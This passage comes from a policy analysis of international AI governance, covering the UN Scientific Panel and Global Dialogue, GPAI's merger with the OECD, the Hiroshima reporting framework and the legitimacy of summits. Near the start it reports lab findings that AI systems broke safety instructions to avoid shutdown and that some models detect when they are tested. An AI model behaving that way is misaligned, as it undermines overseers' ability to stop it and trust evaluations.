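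The figures on concentration will probably go out of date more slowly. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and all other countries together produced 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models.

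The Panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow instructions. It pointed to laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, which makes the results less reliable. Companies largely design the tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share.

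Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before making big decisions, but by the time it arrives it may be too late to act. Members acknowledged that they could not say with confidence whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, what will happen to jobs, or how far AI raises the risk that a non-state group deliberately causes a pandemic. They also found little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work. The Panel left out the military side of chemical and biological misuse because its mandate excludes military AI.

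The panel's speed led to an error in its preliminary report. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter states that about six in ten American workers in 2018 were doing jobs that had not existed in 1940. The error is small, but a minister who reads only the summary will mistake one country's figure for a global one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for a body like this, takes six to seven years over each cycle, which the Council on Foreign Relations points out leaves time for extensive review of drafts. The AI panel plans to consult outside experts more widely now that the preliminary report is out.

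The Panel wants continuing dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists, and lists the venues that already exist, including the four AI summits. It finds these venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" that would complement them, so it is not calling for the summits to end. The passage is also weak evidence that the UN would be a better forum. The Panel states elsewhere that it "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum for such risks, and it did not compare the UN's record with that of the summits.

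### Why the Panel recommends nothing

At the press conference on 1 July, reporters kept asking Bengio and Ressa what governments should do. The US government had just let Anthropic restore two models, Mythos and Fable 5, after forcing the company to withdraw them. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release.

Both co-chairs declined to answer that. The Assembly had asked for a report that was "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio thought the restriction was wise because recommending policies would politicise the Panel's work, which would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) also includes this remark. In the United Nations transcript, he went on to argue that people who mix truth with preferences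 end up distorting the truth, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary as an example. Ressa conceded that the refusal might sound like a cop-out, but argued that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that scientists are free to argue for policies outside the Panel, as he and Ressa both do, and that the UN had created the Global Dialogue to look for agreement on policy. This division of labour is sensible if the Dialogue leads to such agreement, but so far it has had no power to decide anything.

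The report also mixes evidence with advice more than the co-chairs suggested. It says companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls for an urgent shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that produce and spread it. When a South African reporter asked about urgency, Ressa herself listed independent assessment, national safety institutes and incident reporting. A government that dislikes regulation would probably see all of these as recommendations.

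### The dispute over independence

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), from Umeå University in Sweden, complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel was in effect asking the public to trust its members because they are scientists. The researchers said they had no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel, but that outsiders had no way to check.

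Their claims about money and interests are well founded. The Panel named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not separate cash from help in kind. It also published no declarations of members' interests. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. This is weaker than disclosure but still better than what resolution 79/325 requires.

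The criticism of the Panel's consensus is also at least partly fair. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting both agreement and disagreement among scientists, but readers learn only that members broadly agree and that nobody has to endorse every point. Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on", which somewhat supports the critics. The report sets out conflicting studies on jobs and growth, but it doesn't show where the 40 members themselves disagreed.

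Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the Panel warns against relying on companies' own safety tests, yet uses evidence from developers and groups close to them. This point applies most to the section on cyberattacks, which relies heavily on Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, and less to the figures on computing power, which came from outside researchers.

Their complaint about priorities is weaker. They thought the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers existing harms in much less depth. But two of its seven chapters deal with human rights, culture and children, and unequal access comes up in almost all the others. They are right, however, that the Panel never explains how it chose its topics.

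Tucker and colleagues were also concerned about the Panel's independence from governments. Governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI panel faces something similar. Public information had already partly resolved this question. The resolution includes no step for governments to approve the text, the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had explained that advisers who had seen the IPCC's troubles recommended a clean separation. Governments still have less direct influence, since they appoint the members and can decide whether the Panel continues.

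Tucker and colleagues asked for five changes. The Panel could make three of them itself, by publishing its method for reaching conclusions, releasing records of its deliberations and evidence, and showing disagreements openly. The other two would need help from member states and the UN Secretariat. One is a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw, along with full disclosure of funding. The other is a common pool for donors' money, along with a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that runs their secretariat, because that office has its own policy mandate.

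The critics also have some connections to the subject, which they and their publisher disclosed. Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Disclosure lets readers take these connections into account, and it is all the article asks of the Panel.

### What the Dialogue can do

The Global Dialogue has a much simpler structure. It meets once a year for at most two days, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs. For the first session, they were El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, and Estonia's, Rein Tammsaar.

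Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" can take part. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could register to attend and speak, and the co-chairs invited them and governments to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Speaking time was scarce, though. On the first morning, the United Nations programme set aside an hour for the Panel's report, two hours for senior government representatives and one hour for other groups. If all 163 national delegations had spoken in those two hours, each would have had about 44 seconds.

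Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January against two days of scripted national statements. The organisers partly avoided this by adding discussions on four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gap between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights and oversight.

The first session could produce only a co-chairs' summary, which governments did not have to negotiate or sign. The second session's co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, and the results will feed into the review of the Compact. Like the summary, these understandings would not be law, but governments would have to agree on their wording.

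### The first session in Geneva

Six months of consultations preceded the meeting and brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that over half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society groups sent the largest share. The contributors were a very different group from the participants at the Bletchley Park summit.

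As Tanner and colleagues reported, governments put capacity-building first while most other groups put safety first. The contrast is real, but the submission form may exaggerate it. On the copy that the OECD (2026) filled in, respondents could tick up to four of the resolution's seven subjects without ranking them, so the reported "ranking" is presumably a count of ticks. A government could tick both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. Transparency and human oversight also ranked high, according to IT-Online. Submissions were voluntary, so the totals are a poor guide to world opinion.

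Respondents also had very different ideas of success. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance wanted governments to agree on "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should permit. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals during the meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, it suggested that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 session.

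Attendance was high for a first meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* repeats the official count of more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries, but doesn't explain why its participant count is higher.

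*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres used the occasion to announce a pledge on child safety, a network for capacity-building, a global fund for AI and an initiative on the environmental effects of AI. These were his own initiatives, and the delegates did not negotiate them. As at the summits, the speaker announced plans that others will have to carry out.

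The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build real capacity, since access alone is not enough.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
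- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

Few governments would object to any of these four points, which is probably why they were included. None deals specifically with the safety of the most capable systems, although most groups other than governments had put safety first. The red lines are also missing. On the harder questions, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, in a passage quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

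Some participants doubted that their contributions made any difference. According to the Global Network Initiative, discussion groups at a side event in Geneva concluded that international AI governance had created forums for exchanging views but had not made clear how outside contributions shape the results. There were 1,500 submissions and the summary is 18 pages long, so most contributors will struggle to find their input in it.

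Still, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes a reasonable case for judging the first session by a modest standard. The session put the process in place, tested the format and found some common ground. The test will be the next session, in New York in May 2027. On 16 October, the Assembly's President appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs, which gives them under seven months to prepare. South Korea hosted the second AI summit, so its government has experience of both kinds of meeting.

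### What is temporary

The resolution says the Dialogue should meet annually, but it sets venues only for 2026 and 2027, with the 2027 session in New York. It also says the Assembly "may" decide, during its high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, whether both bodies continue.

Sources disagree about when that review will happen. Oweke estimated that it would fall between October 2027 and August 2028, while the Center on International Cooperation gives September 2027. The Compact itself, in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, places the review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. In a December 2025 UN agreement, member states called the review a "2027 high-level meeting", according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*. Together, the two texts put it between September and December 2027.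 This is consistent with the Center's date, but neither text specifies a day. The 2028 review that people sometimes mention is a separate review of the whole Pact for the Future, according to an IISD report on its preparation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Guterres leaves office |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York |
| During 2027 | The Panel's first comprehensive report |
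| September–December 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact |
| 2028 | Review of the Pact for the Future |
| 11 February 2029 | Terms of the Panel's first members end |

The governments that attend in New York will therefore have only four to seven months to turn any common understandings into a decision about the Dialogue's future. The Panel's members can serve for more than a year after the review, but the resolution doesn't say whether they can have a second term or how the UN should replace them.

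It is also unclear what would happen if the review ended without a decision. The resolution has no expiry clause, so supporters could argue that the annual Dialogue continues automatically. But they would still need a conference to attach it to, two new co-chairs and funding. In practice, both bodies probably need the Assembly to act, and a small group of determined governments could make that slow and unpleasant even if they couldn't win a vote.

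### A new Secretary-General and a shortage of money

Guterres will step down before the review, after ten years in office. He convened the Advisory Body, chose the list of Panel members and promoted the Panel and the Dialogue in person, including at the New Delhi summit. Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI. They have a stake in the Panel's survival, since they belong to an advocacy group that proposed an international panel to the Advisory Body.

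The next Secretary-General can't abolish the Panel or the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created them, but will still have a lot of influence in less visible ways. They will write the progress report on which governments base the Compact review, decide how much staff time to give the two bodies, and, under the present rules, draw up the next list of 40 experts. They could more easily drop what Guterres announced in Geneva, since no resolution obliges his successor to pursue a global fund for AI.

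Money is the more immediate problem. Member states often pay their UN contributions late or not in full. Until the summer of 2026, the UN also had to return unspent funds to them, including money it had never received. Guterres called this a Kafkaesque cycle. On 30 June, the day before the Panel published its report, the Assembly agreed to a trial under which the UN returns only money it has. This should ease the cash problem, but it won't make member states pay on time or in full.

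Both bodies are vulnerable to the shortage because they rely on borrowed staff, and an office that has to cut posts will protect its own work first. Travel support for delegates from developing countries comes from voluntary contributions, so a drop in donations could shrink the delegations that distinguish the Dialogue from a smaller forum.

More donations would help, but they would also intensify the dispute over the Panel's independence. The less the UN's regular budget covers, the more the scientists depend on a few governments and foundations. Pooling the money, as Tucker and colleagues suggest, would weaken the link between any one donor and the Panel's work. But donors would no longer have a project to put their name on, so some may lose interest.

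## The Global Partnership on AI and other established bodies

Other organisations were working on AI long before the UN set up its Panel and Dialogue. One of them, the OECD, has already absorbed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a forum rather like the summits. Two national leaders started GPAI, which had no treaty behind it and depended on its members' goodwill.

### How GPAI began and why it struggled

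France and Canada announced in June 2018 that they would establish an International Panel on AI, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recounts. They had the IPCC in mind. Every G7 member except the United States supported the plan at the Biarritz summit in 2019. The United States agreed to support it in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). The panel was renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. The administration also wanted the OECD to host the secretariat and proposed the OECD's AI Principles, a non-binding text from 2019, as GPAI's foundation.

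Fourteen countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on 15 June 2020. Its experts worked in four groups covering responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Research centres in Montreal and Paris, funded by the Canadian and French governments, organised this work.

GPAI attracted members easily, with 28 countries and the EU joining within four years, but it had more trouble producing anything that governments used. Brookings partly blames its structure. The two founders' centres ran the expert groups, so other members felt they had little control and found it nearly impossible to fund another government's centres. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, so its income was uncertain, and staff kept leaving.

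Confusion about GPAI's purpose probably did more damage. Many experts joined believing they would recommend policy. But the United States and some large European countries had insisted from the start that GPAI should supply practical tools and that officials would make policy elsewhere, in places like the OECD. The experts became frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile the OECD, which housed GPAI's secretariat, was producing things governments needed, including a definition of AI and a system for classifying it.

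GPAI's members had to make a decision because the hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023 and they had failed to negotiate a new one, according to GPAI (2024), the concept note that sets out the merger. They extended the agreement by six months and considered either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging with the OECD's own AI work. They chose the merger in March 2024. Ministers had until 28 June, two days before the extension ended, to comment on the final terms, and those who did not respond were counted as approving.

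### GPAI since the merger

The merger created a single partnership of 44 countries under the GPAI name. Six were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All members have an equal say and decide by consensus. Their representatives meet twice a year in a Plenary, which approves the work programme, and ministers meet separately in a Council. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups can speak at these meetings but do not take part in decisions.

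The OECD's core budget pays for most of the secretariat. Members that don't contribute to that budget pay €20,000 a year, down from €54,000 before the merger. Only eight current members are outside the OECD, so their fees bring in €160,000 at most. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Without the OECD, GPAI would need another source of funding.

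GPAI now has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the latest to join, in February 2026. When the merger was announced, an OECD official said that "Africa is a focus" for recruitment (Science|Business, *Two global AI initiatives merge*, 2024), but Senegal is still the only African member. A new member must adhere to the OECD's principles, show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and win the consent of every existing member. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the body China has proposed, classes GPAI as "values-gated" for reasons like these. China is not a member, and any existing member could block it from joining.

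Egypt, Peru and Uruguay have adhered to the principles (*The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, 2026) but do not belong to GPAI.

GPAI's recent work consists mostly of information and tools for policymakers. The summary of its Council meeting held alongside the New Delhi summit (GPAI, 2026) lists a database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a policy toolkit for countries, including non-members. Ministers at the meeting called the merger a success, though they were judging their own partnership. It is hard to say how much GPAI has added, because the OECD was collecting tools and tracking incidents before the merger and would presumably have continued without it.

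### What a forum gains and loses when a larger organisation absorbs it

GPAI gained steady funding, established procedures and a direct route into OECD recommendations. It no longer has to renegotiate a hosting agreement to survive. India and Brazil also gained an equal voice in the OECD's AI work, although they don't belong to the OECD. Their equality is limited because GPAI follows the OECD's rules of procedure and its budget is part of a larger one that the OECD has to adopt.

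In return, the experts gave up some freedom. The Plenary must approve any work that carries the GPAI name, and because it decides by consensus, one government can block a report. Experts may publish under a separate "affiliated brand", but members get three weeks to comment first and the partnership's budget does not pay for the work. The UN's Scientific Panel, by contrast, has full discretion over what it writes, which makes it closer than GPAI to the IPCC for AI that France and Canada wanted.

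The founders also lost control. Their centres and a third in Tokyo have seats on a steering group that prepares decisions but doesn't make them. The official GPAI website stopped updating as soon as ministers announced the merger. Seven months later, Macron hosted his own AI summit in Paris. He may still have been interested in GPAI, but a leader gets more attention for a summit in his own capital than for an OECD programme. A summit series that moved into a standing body would face the same problem.

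GPAI was also unusually easy for the OECD to absorb. The OECD already housed GPAI's secretariat, GPAI's principles came from the OECD, and 22 of its 28 member countries were OECD members. The summits have none of these advantages. If the OECD took them over on GPAI's terms, China would need the consent of every member to keep its seat. The UN could easily include China, but the country hosting a summit would lose much of its freedom to choose the guests and the agenda.

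GPAI had a permanent secretariat from the beginning, as some people want for the summits. It still struggled, because its members disagreed about its purpose and hadn't agreed to fund it properly.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The resulting questionnaire, introduced in February 2025, covers how an organisation manages the risks of its AI, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. OECD (2026) describes version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, as simpler for small companies, with separate questions for organisations that build models, those that build applications and those that only use AI systems.

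By the end of November 2026, about 44 organisations had filed 60 reports, 35 of which appeared in 2026. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but no Chinese company. They also include a preparatory school in South Korea, which illustrates how far the framework has moved from its original focus on advanced AI.

When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By the end of November 2026, fewer than half had filed a report that year. Mistral, which also missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, was among those that had not filed.

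Companies report on themselves in roughly the same format, which makes them easier to compare. But the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publication, and filing one does not certify that a company follows the code. The reports are useful, particularly if companies update them every year, but they fall well short of monitoring in the ordinary sense.

### The Council of Europe's convention

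The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI is the first international treaty on the subject meant to be legally binding. Members negotiated it with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several others, and opened it for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

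The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so three members still have to ratify, plus one more signatory of any kind. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so the treaty cannot take effect before February 2027. Switzerland, the host of the next summit, has signed and is still discussing how to ratify.

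Once the treaty is in force, governments must make sure their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, require testing before first use "where appropriate", give affected people a way to complain, and report on their progress within two years. For private companies, governments can either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will rely on its existing AI Act, so ratification will probably change little for companies there.

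The exemptions matter most for frontier AI. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer may therefore keep its most capable model in-house for months with little or no coverage from the treaty.

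### How the candidates compare

The G20's main contribution so far is a short set of AI principles that its leaders endorsed in June 2019 and that drew on the OECD's. China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD, so the endorsement added China's support to the OECD's ideas. The G20 has the same weakness as the summits, though, because it has no permanent staff and the country in the chair largely decides how much time AI gets.

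UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the most widely supported agreement, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 member states backed in November 2021. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) lists its ten principles, including proportionality, human oversight and fairness. The recommendation does not bind governments. It offers little specific guidance on today's most capable systems because governments agreed on it a year before ChatGPT appeared.

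The ITU's strengths are technical standards and getting people online. It runs AI for Good, an annual conference and trade fair in Geneva, and the first Global Dialogue took place alongside the 2026 edition. Companies can join the ITU, but only states can vote.

| Body | Members | Legal force | Staff | Role of companies | Coverage of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and GPAI | 46 countries and the EU; not China | Non-binding principles | OECD secretariat, outside research centres | Observers and experts, no vote | Studies it but does not test models |
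| G7 Hiroshima framework | G7 countries and the EU; about 44 organisations report | Voluntary code | None of its own; the OECD runs it | Report on their own practices | Yes, though now much broader |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Non-binding principles | No permanent staff | Consulted | General principles only |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding once in force | Council of Europe secretariat | Helped with drafting; states choose how to regulate them | Most systems in use; little before release |
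| UNESCO | 194 states in 2024 | Non-binding recommendation | Permanent secretariat | Consulted | General ethics only |
| ITU and AI for Good | 194 states | Voluntary technical standards on AI | Permanent secretariat | Can join without a vote; speak and exhibit | Very little |

Nothing in the table combines binding rules, Chinese membership and detailed coverage of frontier AI. The convention comes closest on law, but China had no part in drafting it and could join only after it enters into force, and only if all the parties consent.

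### Which tasks could these bodies take over?

The G7 and G20 are the obvious choices for political attention because their leaders already meet every year. The G20 includes both the United States and China. The G7 includes the United States but not China, though it has recently shown that it can bring the heads of AI companies into its discussions. In both groups, AI has to compete for attention with wars, trade and other current events.

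The OECD is well placed to help assess evidence. Its data on policies, investment and computing power would complement the Scientific Panel's reports. It is also the best candidate to collect incident reports, since it already defines and tracks incidents.

Rules could come from several organisations. The Council of Europe has a treaty on human rights, the ITU and private standards bodies write technical standards, and the OECD and UNESCO have principles that most governments accept. The ITU and UNESCO are well suited to building capacity because nearly every country that needs help is already a member. The OECD's policy toolkit could contribute advice, but not infrastructure such as data centres.

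The Hiroshima framework is the nearest substitute for the Seoul company commitments, and it has better arrangements for regular reporting. However, Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments but have filed no reports under the Hiroshima framework. A G7 code is unlikely to bring them in, even if the OECD would accept their reports.

Other important jobs have no international body to do them at all:

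- Examining the most capable models before release, with the power to demand access from companies in more than one country.
- Checking whether companies' public reports about safety are true.
- Coordinating governments' response during a serious AI emergency, as opposed to recording incidents afterwards.
- Giving poorer countries computing power and access to advanced models on a large scale.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested an organisation to set standards for advanced AI and a public-private partnership, modelled partly on the vaccine alliance Gavi, to buy access for countries that lack it. The paper cautioned that the standards organisation might have to cover the countries whose companies lead the field, which today means at least the United States and China. Setting up such an organisation would also take time. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry,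 Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) points out that building bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, took decades and required treaties.

The summits don't do these jobs either, so closing them would not create the gaps.

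## Legitimacy: the argument that every country should have a say

A body with the power to inspect AI models before release, or to decide who gets access to them, would affect people whose governments had no part in creating it. Supporters of the UN argue that only a forum open to every country could legitimately hold such power, and many of them apply the same standard to the milder work the summits do today. According to Oweke, many of the countries that pushed for the Global Dialogue see legitimacy as its value.

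### Fair procedure and good results

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule. Such an institution is entitled to make rules and impose consequences for breaking them, and people have a moral reason to respect the rules even when they would have preferred different ones. An institution can have this right whether or not people believe it does, but their belief matters in practice because the institution needs public support to work.

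There are two main ways to justify such a right, which *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) calls input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government "by the people", depends on a procedure that responds to what the governed want. Output legitimacy, or government "for the people", depends on solving their problems. Scharpf was writing about democracies and thought that doing well on one could not fully make up for doing badly on the other. By that standard, a meeting that hears 193 governments but changes nothing has a weak claim to authority, as does a small group that reaches a sensible agreement without consulting the other people it affects.

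In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output, such as its transparency, accountability and openness to consultation. Many complaints about the summits concern throughput. A host can invite thousands of people and still write the declaration without letting any of them see the process.

The more a forum asks of people, the more legitimacy it needs. Scharpf points out that policies need stronger justification when they damage interests that people care about. The summits and the Global Dialogue both produce non-binding texts, so neither rules in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, and both need less legitimacy than a regulator would. That would change quickly if either began deciding which models companies may release.

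### The argument from universal membership

The case for the UN has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI affects every country.
2. The countries it affects should help make the rules.
3. A summit leaves the guest list and the agenda to one host.
4. Only the UN seats all states as equals.
5. AI governance should therefore move to the UN.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI affects every country. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries risk becoming dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) notes that the minerals and data used to build AI come from all over the world, and that companies deploy the same general-purpose models across borders.

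Being affected by AI does not obviously entitle a country to help make the rules. The philosophical essay *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* argues that, at the global level, being affected by a decision does not entitle someone to a vote on it, because countries do not yet depend on one another enough. AI may be an exception in some respects. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would cross every border, whereas a hospital's choice of scheduling software mostly concerns its own country. The case for giving every country a say is therefore much stronger for some AI rules than for others.

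Supporters of the UN can also argue from a more modest premise. The South Centre asks only that a handful of large economies not decide alone, and António Guterres made much the same point to the New Delhi summit, according to Digital Watch. A right to be heard would satisfy this demand and is much easier to defend than an equal vote.

### How many countries were left out?

The best-known evidence of exclusion is the Advisory Body's 2024 count of which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 members belonged to all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 member states (61%) belonged to none. Every country in the Western group and all but one in Eastern Europe had joined at least one. But 48 of Africa's 54 countries had joined none, along with 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

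The regional figures add up to 118, so the number is sound, but it is weaker evidence against the summits than it seems because only two of the seven initiatives, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, came from the summit series. The others were the OECD and G20 principles, a GPAI declaration, a G7 statement and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. Some of these were closed to most countries by design. The Advisory Body also left out UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions. Including these would have brought nearly every country into at least one initiative.

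The count is also out of date. Of the endorsers in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), 89 appear to be countries. Assuming they are all UN members, at least 14 of the 118 have since endorsed this summit declaration, because only 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives in 2024. More than 100 countries still have not endorsed it, and those that have did not necessarily help write it.

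### Why tax and debt come into it

Oweke compares the push for a UN role in AI with two other campaigns. Many developing countries want a UN convention on tax cooperation because they consider the OECD's deal on taxing rights unfair to them. Indebted countries have also obtained a borrowers' platform at the UN to counter a system that creditors largely run. In both cases, countries are trying to correct arrangements that others designed. With AI, they hope to act earlier, before they depend on technology and rules they did not help develop.

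The comparison explains the motive well, because governments can usually influence rules more easily while people are still writing them. A government that arrives late has to persuade the countries that benefit from the existing rules to give something up.

Oweke's argument is less convincing as a forecast. Governments control their own tax laws, so a new tax treaty could directly change what companies pay and to whom. But a country's dependence on foreign AI comes mostly from who owns the chips, models and data, and moving AI governance to the UN would not redistribute those. Oweke's examples show that many countries want to use the UN for such problems, but not yet that the UN can solve them.

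### What a host controls

Summits clearly left too much to the host at the start, but the attendance figures show that this criticism needs some qualification after New Delhi.

| Meeting | Governments | People | Who could attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | About 100 | Invited guests |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 100 countries, counting non-government guests | Over 1,000 | Invited guests |
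| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 100 | 600,000 recorded | The public, but not at every session |
| Global Dialogue, 2026 | 163 | Over 3,000 | All UN members; others by registration |

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives the summit attendance numbers, and the United Nations' *FAQ* gives the Dialogue's figures. The 600,000 figure is weak evidence of consultation because it counts everyone who came to a very large public event, but it does show that a host can admit the public without needing anyone's permission.

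The Indian government also set up working groups before the summit and put civil society sessions on the main programme. Hickok and colleagues, who helped run one event for more than 400 experts, acknowledge this progress. But they report that civil society was not allowed in on the day of the Prime Minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. As they put it, "the contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted". The host can therefore withdraw access, and the next host does not have to offer it.

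Hosts also make less visible choices. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, complained that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson was on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers put in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

Earlier summits were less open. DFRLab reported that in Paris, governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second and wrote the communiqué without outside input. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, found that hosts had consistently reserved the second day for private talks between governments and companies, with very few civil society groups present.

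Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but rarely let them help set the agenda or make decisions. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), an attendee's account of the New Delhi summit, is less critical. It agrees that many of the top sessions were open to only a few people, but describes the wider debates as hopeful and says the world needs somewhere for leaders, companies and researchers to meet.

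### Do companies have too much influence at the UN as well?

Critics of the summits often complain of corporate capture, in which companies gain control over a process meant to serve the public. Alanoca and Okolo make this charge against the New Delhi summit, where they say companies set much of the tone and influenced what words like "sovereignty" and "regulation" meant. The AI Now Institute worries that by celebrating voluntary promises, summits create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

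Moving to a UN venue would not necessarily help. Alanoca and Okolo say that almost half of the speakers at the ITU's 2025 AI for Good summit came from technology companies, and that the event censored the researcher Abeba Birhane on AI's effects on society. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the AI for Good Global Commission, which includes company executives and heads of state, has no members from civil society or academia, and that critics protested in an open letter to the head of the ITU.

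The commission is the more serious case because whoever picked its members chose to leave out the people most likely to disagree with the executives. The commission cannot make rules, however, which limits the damage. A technology fair will naturally have many speakers from technology companies, and their number does not prove that they controlled anything.

AI for Good and the Global Dialogue were also separate events, although they took place back to back in the same conference centre. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now thought that the Dialogue had raised the alarm about humanitarian risks, while AI for Good had spent the week "listening to what the industry say 'good' means". People who want to move AI governance to "the UN" should therefore specify which part of it they mean.

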